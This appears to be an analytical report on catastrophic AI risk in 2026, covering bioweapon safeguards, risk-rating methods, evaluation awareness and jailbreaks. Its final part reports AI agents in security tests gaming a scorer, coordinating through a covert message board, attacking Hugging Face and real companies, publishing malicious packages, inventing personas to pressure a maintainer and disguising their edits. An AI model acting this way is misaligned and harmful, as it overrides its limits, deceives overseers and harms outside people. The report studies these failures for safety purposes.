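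Human responses would have to fail at every stage. A company might miss an escaped model for weeks, as OpenAI did with some of the summer's intrusions. But extinction would also require governments, armies, health services and isolated communities to fail, most of them after the danger had become obvious. The more people an attack killed, the harder the survivors would try to stop it. Vermeer's conclusion that an AI would have to conceal its actions until it was ready reflects this.

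### Biological and chemical weapons

A person who wanted mass death could supply the aim that a model lacks and do the physical work. Anthropic uses two thresholds for this danger. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

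In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, though it found it hard to be fully confident either way. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought the model could probably speed up expert teams and materially improve their chances of success.

Anthropic's strongest evidence on CB-2 came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Independent graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams, which suggested to Anthropic that the model had removed the advantage of specialist knowledge.

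This is weak evidence because there were only six teams. If specialist knowledge made no difference and the ranking were random, non-specialists would take the top two places one time in five. The result is therefore consistent with Anthropic's interpretation, but it doesn't rule out a modest advantage for specialists that was hidden by chance. The teams also produced only written plans and didn't have to make them work in a laboratory.

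In trials closer to the actual danger, the model helped substantially, but its help had limits. In one, five teams of three people used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack on paper. They reported moderate to high help with most steps, but less with acquiring and producing the agent, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. In a separate chemical trial, seven chemists with access to the model did significantly better than three who had only the internet. Their plans still ran into physical problems that the model could not solve. The model also made arithmetic errors and presented invented quantities with the same confidence as ones it had looked up. A novice, who needs the help most, is less likely than an expert to catch such errors.

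In the International AI Safety Report 2026, Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts wrote that several developers had released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. WDBO, a radio station, reported in September that Anthropic had detected unnamed people trying to get its models to help with research that might have contributed to such a weapon.

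Anthropic added classifiers to Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 that it released to the public. These separate programs detect dangerous requests and block them or pass them to a weaker model. They also interrupt some harmless requests, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes retraining the biology classifier to interrupt far fewer.

A classifier also has to be switched on to work. Anthropic released its first models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, until April 2026, none of these filters covered the platforms through which contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking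 and the recording of suspicious exchanges, so nobody received a warning.

Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the contractors. Many of those vendors could not have screened out even people with the basic training that the CB-1 threshold describes, and Anthropic admitted that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one. When it discovered the problem, it had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything people had written during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises to test the safeguards, and the remaining 62 came from neither.

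The small remainder is reassuring about what happened, provided that the reviewing model caught most of the dangerous conversations, but much less reassuring about the safeguards. Anthropic took this threat seriously enough to build special filters, yet it left them off for tens of thousands of strangers and did not notice for almost a year. According to thezvi, the main worry should be that similar mistakes exist elsewhere, and Anthropic shared that worry. Risk estimates that assume the filters work on every conversation are too low.

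### Cyberattacks

People already use AI in cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and assesses how much AI helped from the speed, scale and depth of each attack. Anthropic's investigators saw a more pronounced risk across the whole course of an attack, since AI lets attackers with fewer resources work faster and against more targets. They thought public discussion concentrated too much on AI finding new ways to exploit software.

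The International AI Safety Report also found that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in their operations. It left open whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, which is why Anthropic gave Mythos 5, without its cyber safeguards, to selected organisations that protect important software.

A cyberattack on power grids, hospitals or banks could be catastrophic, but it could hardly be existential by itself, because most people would survive, along with their knowledge and most of their equipment. It could contribute to extinction mainly by giving a model, or someone using one, control of something more dangerous, such as nuclear weapons. Vermeer found that even an attacker who somehow gained control of every nuclear weapon would probably fail to kill everyone.

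### When misuse would be existential

According to thezvi, Anthropic's August report considers human extinction from a pathogen alone implausible, but says a new biological weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as Covid-19. He agreed that extinction this way was unlikely. To estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe ten times as damaging as Covid-19 or worse, Anthropic gave each potential attacker a 1% to 10% chance of attempting to develop such a weapon, each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success, and each successful weapon a 5% to 20% chance of use per decade.

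Multiplying these gives between one chance in 200,000 and one in 500 per decade for a single attacker. For ten potential attackers, the range is roughly one in 20,000 to one in 50, which matches the one thezvi quotes from the report. He thought even the upper end was too low. States that believed they could succeed would be more likely to try, so the chances of an attempt and of success are not independent, and AI could raise both. He also thought Anthropic had underestimated accidental releases, which have happened before.

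These numbers are all for a catastrophe, so the chance of an existential one must be lower. A laboratory leak could start a terrible pandemic, but Vermeer's team thought that extinction would require further deliberate attacks after society had begun to collapse. A human group that tried this would depend on the same collapsing supply of food, power and medicine as its victims. It would also have to want everyone dead, including its own members, whereas most states and terrorist groups want something from the survivors.

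A misuse catastrophe is more likely to become existential through what happens afterwards. A pandemic might lead to a nuclear war, and the survivors of both might never rebuild. Or a government might use obedient AI systems for surveillance, policing and war until no opposition could ever remove it, which would permanently destroy most of humanity's potential without weapons of mass destruction or misalignment. But past dictatorships have depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse orders. To be sure of staying in power permanently, a regime would have to replace most of them with AI, and present models can't do that many jobs reliably enough.

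### Weights that nobody can recall

Some developers, including Meta with its Llama models and the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish model weights for anyone to download. A person with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's knowledge. The developer can take down its own copy, but it can't find or delete the others, which may be in many countries. Withdrawing a dangerous model removes its direct risk only if the developer controls every copy.

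The safeguards described above work because Anthropic runs the model on computers it controls. Anthropic could add classifiers to Fable 5, adjust them later, ban an abusive customer and turn on the contractors' missing filters once it discovered the mistake. None of this is possible with a downloaded model. Whoever runs it can leave out any separate filter and train the model further until it stops refusing.

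*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, some with downloadable weights and some without, on many safety problems. Llama models appeared robust when researchers asked directly for harmful content. When the researchers used five kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training, successful attacks increased severalfold and in some cases by orders of magnitude. The Claude models held up much better, and DeepSeek's ranked close to OpenAI's. But a good ranking means less for a downloadable model, because the test leaves the model's safety training in place and someone with the weights can remove it.

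A downloaded model can also become more dangerous after its release, because users may connect it to better tools, train it on specialised data or find cheaper ways to run many copies. An evaluation on the day of release can't measure what people will be able to do with the model five years later. The developer has no further influence over the risk by then, but it won't necessarily rise, because society's defences may also improve, for example through faster vaccine production.

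This permanence does little harm when a model gives no meaningful help with weapons, and publishing the weights lets outside researchers examine the model and keeps users from depending on one company's decisions. The permanence becomes a serious problem as downloadable models approach CB-1 or CB-2, because a developer that discovers its mistake after publishing the weights cannot correct it.

Theft could make a closed model just as hard to recall. Anthropic acknowledged that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It did not think such states were prioritizing this. If a state did steal the weights, its copy would still work even if Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 from all its customers.

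## How the catastrophic risk of a single model is assessed

A company that builds a model can judge its dangers with evidence that outsiders lack, such as the model's training data, unpublished test results and records of what the model does for the company's staff. Anthropic has published its conclusions in risk reports since October 2025, so readers can follow one rating across several models and see what changed it.

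### From evidence to a rating

A risk report covers particular models on a particular date. Anthropic published its latest one on 14 August 2026, as Constantin reported, but it covers the models the company had on 15 July, including those it used only internally.

The next step is to state the threat models. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists four: sabotage by a model, very rapid automated research, known chemical or biological weapons, and new chemical or biological weapons. Cyberattacks were not among the main threat models in February or August. thezvi understood the argument that a cyberattack alone is not catastrophic enough, but thought Anthropic needed to include cyberattacks in practice.

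Sabotage here means that a model with extensive access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by about half or more, for example from 10% to 15%. Such sabotage might not hurt anyone at the time. This rating is therefore mostly about how a current model could make the path to stronger ones more dangerous, and much less about sudden attacks on humanity.

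Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview divides the evidence into two parts, because a model does harm only if it attempts something harmful and succeeds. To judge whether the model would make such an attempt, Anthropic's staff audited its behaviour, watched it during trial use inside the company, examined its training data and compared it with earlier models. They examined their monitoring and security to judge whether an attempt would succeed. A model that was good at concealment would look safer in the audit and be harder to stop, so tests of this ability count towards both judgements.

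The rating has two versions. Marginal risk is what Anthropic's models add to the danger from other developers' models. Absolute risk is the danger if every developer had similar models and practices. A company that reported only marginal risk could mislead people. If five companies offered equally dangerous models, each could truthfully claim that withdrawing its own would do little to reduce the danger.

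Bowman and colleagues called their pilot a "risk report" because "safety case" might have implied that they had shown the risk to be below a preset limit. They only described the level of risk they saw, so a rating of "low" does not mean that the risk met such a limit. In February, Anthropic argued separately that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", and it counted as a benefit the good it could do by remaining a leading AI company.

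### How one rating changed

The ratings of misalignment risk below come from Anthropic's risk reports and from the system cards it publishes with new models.

| Date | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
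| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Low |

By April, the risk had risen but was still "very low". Mythos Preview was much more capable than Opus 4.6, and people used it with less supervision. Anthropic also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It considered the errors tolerable for this model but wrote that the same standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models".

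The threat model had also changed. The February version included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but the April version excluded "honest mistakes", so the two ratings measure slightly different things. thezvi objects to the narrower version because most of what went wrong at OpenAI in the summer was incidental harm.

Anthropic's rating of the alignment risk from Mythos 5 rose between June and August, although the model was the same. In June, Anthropic (2026) rated the risk "very low", after correcting a summary that said "low". On 24 July, it still described Fable 5, the public version of the model, as posing very low risk, but three weeks later it rated Mythos 5 "low". In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after it disclosed what its models had done in cybersecurity tests. It considers those actions misaligned but narrow in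 scope.

Uncertainty alone can raise an estimate of risk. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a model's risk is 0.01% and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 1%. The average estimate is about 0.11%. If an incident shifts those probabilities to 70% and 30%, the average rises to about 0.31%, even though the model is as dangerous as before.

### The claims behind "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August bases the rating on eight claims. The calculation behind them separates three kinds of misalignment: known misalignment, unknown severe misalignment that appears in many situations ("pervasive"), and unknown severe misalignment that appears only in particular ones ("context-dependent"). The risk from each is:

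risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The sum of the three is the total risk from the dangers that Anthropic covers. thezvi accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that it is useful, because he does not know how anyone could measure its terms. The assessment therefore has to rely on the claims where measurement isn't possible.

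| Claim | What would overturn it |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose | Proof that a model had hidden serious misbehaviour from its developer for a long time |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Severe damage from a familiar fault, or signs that it served an aim beyond the task |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Its discovery in a similar model that had passed the same tests |
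| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | A realistic situation in which a trusted model reliably turned dangerous |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | A serious attempt that Anthropic missed or found too late |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent it from unknown pervasive misalignment | Exercises in which safeguards failed against a model that was misaligned throughout |
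| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | A grave danger from a route that Anthropic had not considered |
| 8. The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Evidence that someone had secretly corrupted a model's training |

The first claim supports most of the others, and according to thezvi, Anthropic concedes that many of them would fail if it were false. For example, Anthropic often argues that its staff would have seen signs by now if a model were badly misaligned, which assumes that the model can't hide those signs.

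The evidence for low risk weakened slightly in September. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks without detection. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor. Its monitoring of internal use found no long-term strategic deception, but this result is less reassuring for a model that is better at hiding such deception.

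Anthropic bases the second claim on its finding that models misbehave to complete their current task. thezvi thinks the claim is reasonable for catastrophic harm but worries that Anthropic relies too heavily on this finding. The evidence was also incomplete because Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of an incident involving Mythos 5 at the UK's AI Security Institute.

The third claim is based partly on experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned. Small changes to Anthropic's normal training did not readily produce subtle or coherent misalignment. But those experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 models, and Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview's much greater capability significantly limited its confidence that the results would carry over. thezvi still agrees with the claim, because somebody would probably have noticed misalignment that showed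 up almost everywhere.

He finds the arguments for the fourth claim pretty weak. Misalignment that appears only in rare situations could still be dangerous, because those might be the situations in which the model is confident that nobody is testing it, or has a lot to gain. A small share of all conversations could then include most of the dangerous ones.

In its fifth claim, Anthropic assumes that a misaligned model would usually have to try more than once. If monitors had an independent 30% chance of catching each attempt, they would have an 83% chance of catching at least one of five. But if whatever hid one attempt hid all five, the chance would stay at 30%. Anthropic's record gives some reason for doubt, since, as thezvi points out, the company did not notice that its models had unintended internet access during some evaluations until events at OpenAI prompted a large review.

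He disagrees outright with the sixth claim, because pervasive misalignment that nobody knew about would already have got past Anthropic's checks. Anthropic claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to work in that case, and the rating depends more on its belief that such misalignment will not arise.

The seventh claim depends on a list of eight pathways, including undermining safety research, corrupting future models, escaping the company's control, and interfering with other AI developers or governments. thezvi considers the list useful but does not think that ruling out these dangers rules out the rest. Anthropic planned its defences with these eight in mind, so success against them is weak evidence of how well the defences would work against a danger it did not foresee.

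The incidents explain why Anthropic became less certain, but he also notes that the eighth claim alone would have ruled out a "very low" rating. The total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so if the risk from engineered misalignment is "low", the total must be at least "low".

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind classify models

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have frameworks that classify models by what they can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A capability is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could create unprecedented ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires safeguards before it releases a model with High capability, and also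 during development if the capability is Critical.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company runs early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one of these levels. In September 2025, it extended the framework to models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

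These ratings don't estimate how likely a catastrophe is, because a High model with good safeguards could be less dangerous than a weaker model with none. A "High" rating from OpenAI therefore doesn't mean that a model is more dangerous than a "low" one from Anthropic. Anthropic's closest equivalents are thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2, which cover chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

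A company may have to act before it knows which class a model belongs in. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI had released Astra by 8 September.

### Words without probabilities

"Low" has no agreed numerical meaning. One reader might take it as one chance in 10,000 and another as one in 100. If eight successive generations each had that risk, the total would be 0.08% for the first reader and 7.7% for the second. The same rating might reassure the first reader and make the second want to stop development. A broad category can also hide a trend, as in April, when Anthropic thought the risk had risen but still called it very low.

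Numerical estimates would let people check whether Anthropic's judgements are consistent with one another, though they would not make those judgements precise, because nobody has observed how often such models cause catastrophes. Anthropic did give numbers for a new biological weapon in August, and its highest estimate was about 400 times its lowest. A range that wide is awkward to publish, but readers learn far more about the uncertainty from it than from one word.

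Anthropic's misalignment rating also can't be compared with Hubinger's estimate for human extinction, because the rating covers the risk that certain models will contribute to significantly harmful outcomes, most of which would fall far short of extinction.

### Companies grading themselves

Anthropic writes the rules, runs most of the tests and decides the rating. It publishes the reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework. The current version took effect on 8 July 2026, a week before the date that the August report covers. Between the February and August reports, Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. thezvi found the new research threshold acceptable but worried that the weapons threshold depends only on whether a model can replace scarce experts. He expects Anthropic to change or get around a threshold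 if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even if the model crosses no threshold. If he is right, the policy guides Anthropic's judgement much more than it constrains it.

Outside reviewers have provided some check. METR and an internal Anthropic team that included Hubinger reviewed the 2025 pilot report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts. According to Bowman and colleagues, both groups endorsed the rating but had doubts about some of the arguments and evidence. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic again gave METR an unredacted version and sent it a revised report after the first round of review (METR, 2026).

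The August misalignment rating had a lighter review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, using only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. As thezvi noted, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested its own external review but had not.

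Access to unpublished evidence can change a reviewer's conclusion. When METR (2026) reviewed the February rating for automated research, it agreed with the rating but would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the published evidence. For the August report, it had extensive unpublished data on the same subject. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

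Reviewers can also miss facts that the company itself doesn't know. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known biological and chemical weapons as very low but not negligible, and listed its real-time classifiers among the safeguards. It did not yet know that it had left the biological classifiers off for its contractors, so one of the reasons for the rating was partly false, though the rating may still have been right.

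### Tests that models outgrow or recognise

Researchers call a test saturated when strong models all do so well on it that their scores no longer distinguish them. METR's tasks were nearly saturated for Opus 4.6. Before the release of Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR therefore had to judge what the model couldn't do partly from past trends, information from Anthropic and qualitative weaknesses in the model's work. Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success.

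Anthropic has the same difficulty. According to Axios, it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored in the range associated with one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people. Both are fair criticisms of the test, but they left Anthropic unable to tell whether a model that scored in that range had crossed the threshold.

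Evaluation awareness weakens the evidence on behaviour. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to look for signs that Mythos 5.2, released in November, was treating the situation as a test. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

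cheema complained that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model that recognises a test might behave better because it thinks someone is watching. It might also behave worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake. What matters for the rating is whether the model behaves consistently either way, and a count of how often it notices can't settle that.

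Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and the audit would expose that tendency nine times out of ten. A clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If half of all models with the tendency would recognise the audit and behave well, a clean result lowers it only to about 6%. The auditor therefore needs to know how often a dangerous model would adapt to a test, which could be very different from how often a harmless one would. thezvi similarly argues that evaluation awareness undermines an alignment audit much more if the model is dangerously misaligned.

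### Successors and internal models

A rating applies to the models it names. The August report covered misalignment in Mythos 5 and Model 2 and how it might spread to later models, but did not rate those later models. Anthropic released Opus 5 nine days after the report's cut-off date, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic can update its assessment in each system card, as it did for Mythos 5.1. But citing the August rating as evidence about AI in general extends it to models that nobody had assessed at the time.

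METR's observations date from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before it published them. During those weeks, Anthropic had a stronger model than the one its customers were using. Such gaps matter because the sabotage threat model is largely about the access a model has inside the company. Anthropic wrote in April that Mythos Preview already did research, coding and security work there, which gave it the opportunity to perform most of the harmful actions Anthropic was assessing.

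A model could look unremarkable to the public and still be unusually good at the work through which it could affect its successors. The clearest case is Model 2, the unreleased model that Anthropic's staff were already using heavily in July. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely trains without intending to release them. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on an index of general capability, a lead that thezvi equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. thezvi suspects that Anthropic had not tried to give it broad skills.

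Anthropic did include Model 2 in its rating, so outsiders can learn more about internal models from the August report than they would from a system card for a released model. They still know little about how internal models behave in daily use. Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, had asked Anthropic how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container (the restricted environment in which it is supposed to work). In a follow-up letter to Dario Amodei, published in September, he complained that Anthropic's reply did not address the question (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

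In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. These fears do not contradict the August rating, which covered the older models Anthropic had in July. The employees were also judging whether release was safe, which depends partly on what outside users would do with a model. Their beliefs are weaker evidence than a published argument that others can check, but they concern newer models that the published arguments had not yet covered. Keeping such a model inside the company reduces the danger from outside users, but the model can still sabotage the company's own research.

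## What the 2026 security incidents show about present models

The cybersecurity tests that made Anthropic less certain about Mythos 5 were part of a series of incidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government each found that models they had asked to hack a practice target had gone on to attack real people or organisations.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an unreleased research model, which did most of what followed. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. It intended to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another.

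To pass a task, an agent had to use a particular flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI had accidentally made some of the tasks impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, agents given these tasks found they could leave messages for one another in a service that supplied them with software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used OpenAI's records to reconstruct what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the service as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

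Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them. So they looked for ways to fool it, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information.

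According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 server workers in Hugging Face's live systems, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that they also reached five customer datasets. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets.

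OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed other cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alert led staff to similar activity, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. It detected suspicious activity again on 19 July and connected this activity to Hugging Face the next day, a week after the attack had ended.

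*Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) described other agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems and left about 18,000 posts on a German programmers' wiki, where they traded answers and ways around their restrictions. Researchers also linked OpenAI's agents to hundreds of malicious packages on RubyGems, a public software repository, in May.

### Four Claude models on the open internet

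After OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, from January. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. Each model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

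In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this case less closely than the others.

Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and almost never questioned this. It attacked the company in four runs, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records.

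An internal research model lost its target when the practice machine shut down automatically. It tested whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, and broke into nearby systems it mistook for other competitors' targets. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. Its stopping may have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

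Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the repository most people use to install Python software, in the hope that its fictional target would install it. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages in isolation. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter its owner's live database. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as a simulation.

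### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure what the models could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. It ran an exercise 122 times with seven models. Mythos 5 acted against real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35.

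In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

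The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI's *Incident Report* found no real-world harm. But the report said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, because it depended on people being careful rather than on a technical barrier. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour.

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

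### Operational failure and misalignment

Some of the blame belongs to the people who ran the tests. They set tasks that the models could not complete, left connections open and, in OpenAI's case, continued testing after an alert. Anthropic thinks its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended. In July it described the first three as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that their surroundings were simulated.

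By September, Anthropic no longer accepted that explanation. It had shown each piece of evidence from the Mythos 5 run to fresh copies of the model, which judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. So the model could recognise a real system, but rarely did so while trying to finish the task.

Anthropic also replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to the malicious package. When it gave the model stronger evidence that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model carried on about as often as before. It gave up its original route only when Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the target was live on the public internet. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards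 whatever justified continuing, and that the model was reckless about the harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, reached a similar conclusion about AISI's case. They resumed the attack in a simulation after adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. Mythos 5 continued in every sample, even though, when asked directly, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas ordinary confusion would probably have produced some errors in the other direction.

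Other models shared Mythos 5's fault. Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause real harm, though the size of the gap between what they said and what they did depended on the wording of the question.

Out-Law News pointed out that AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet. This is a fair criticism of the test, but it does little to excuse the agents' behaviour. AISI had assumed that models with alignment training would not need to be told, and a person hired for the same exercise would hardly need a rule against deceiving strangers. OpenAI's agents recognised, without such a rule, that attacking Hugging Face was wrong.

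Instructions also lost their effect quickly. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 immediately before a harmful action to stay within the exercise, the model stopped 90% of the time. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped only 40% of the time. A rule given at the start of a day-long task may therefore have little effect by the end.

The incidents required both an operational failure, which let the models reach outsiders, and an alignment failure, which led the models to interfere with them. The operational failures are easier to correct. AISI can restrict its network, but Anthropic looked in its training for a single root cause of the biased reasoning and did not find one. Isolation is also not an option for the many jobs in which an agent needs the internet.

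Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to hack anything, but there is at least one reported exception. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) mentions an agent in Australia that hacked a gym's booking system and removed someone else's reservation after its user wanted a place in an early-morning class. The security expert Bruce Schneier called this "genie-like behavior", in which a wish comes true in a way the user did not expect.

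### Why the damage was small

The incidents can look reassuring because nobody was hurt when models broke into companies, and the companies could repair the damage. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* found the speed and autonomy of the Hugging Face attack new, but not its methods, and recommended familiar defences. According to a post on Redwood Research's blog, models at the level of Mythos seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The incidents also showed no sign of the lasting aim that an extinction plan would need. OpenAI's agents were trying to get a passing score, and Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task in any of its four cases.

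This is good evidence that the direct risk is low, but little of that is due to quick containment. OpenAI contained its agents on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Activity had fallen because many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified, and because the agents had found little that would help them fool the scorer. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January incident. AISI acted within an hour of its alert, but by then Mythos 5 had had three days to act.

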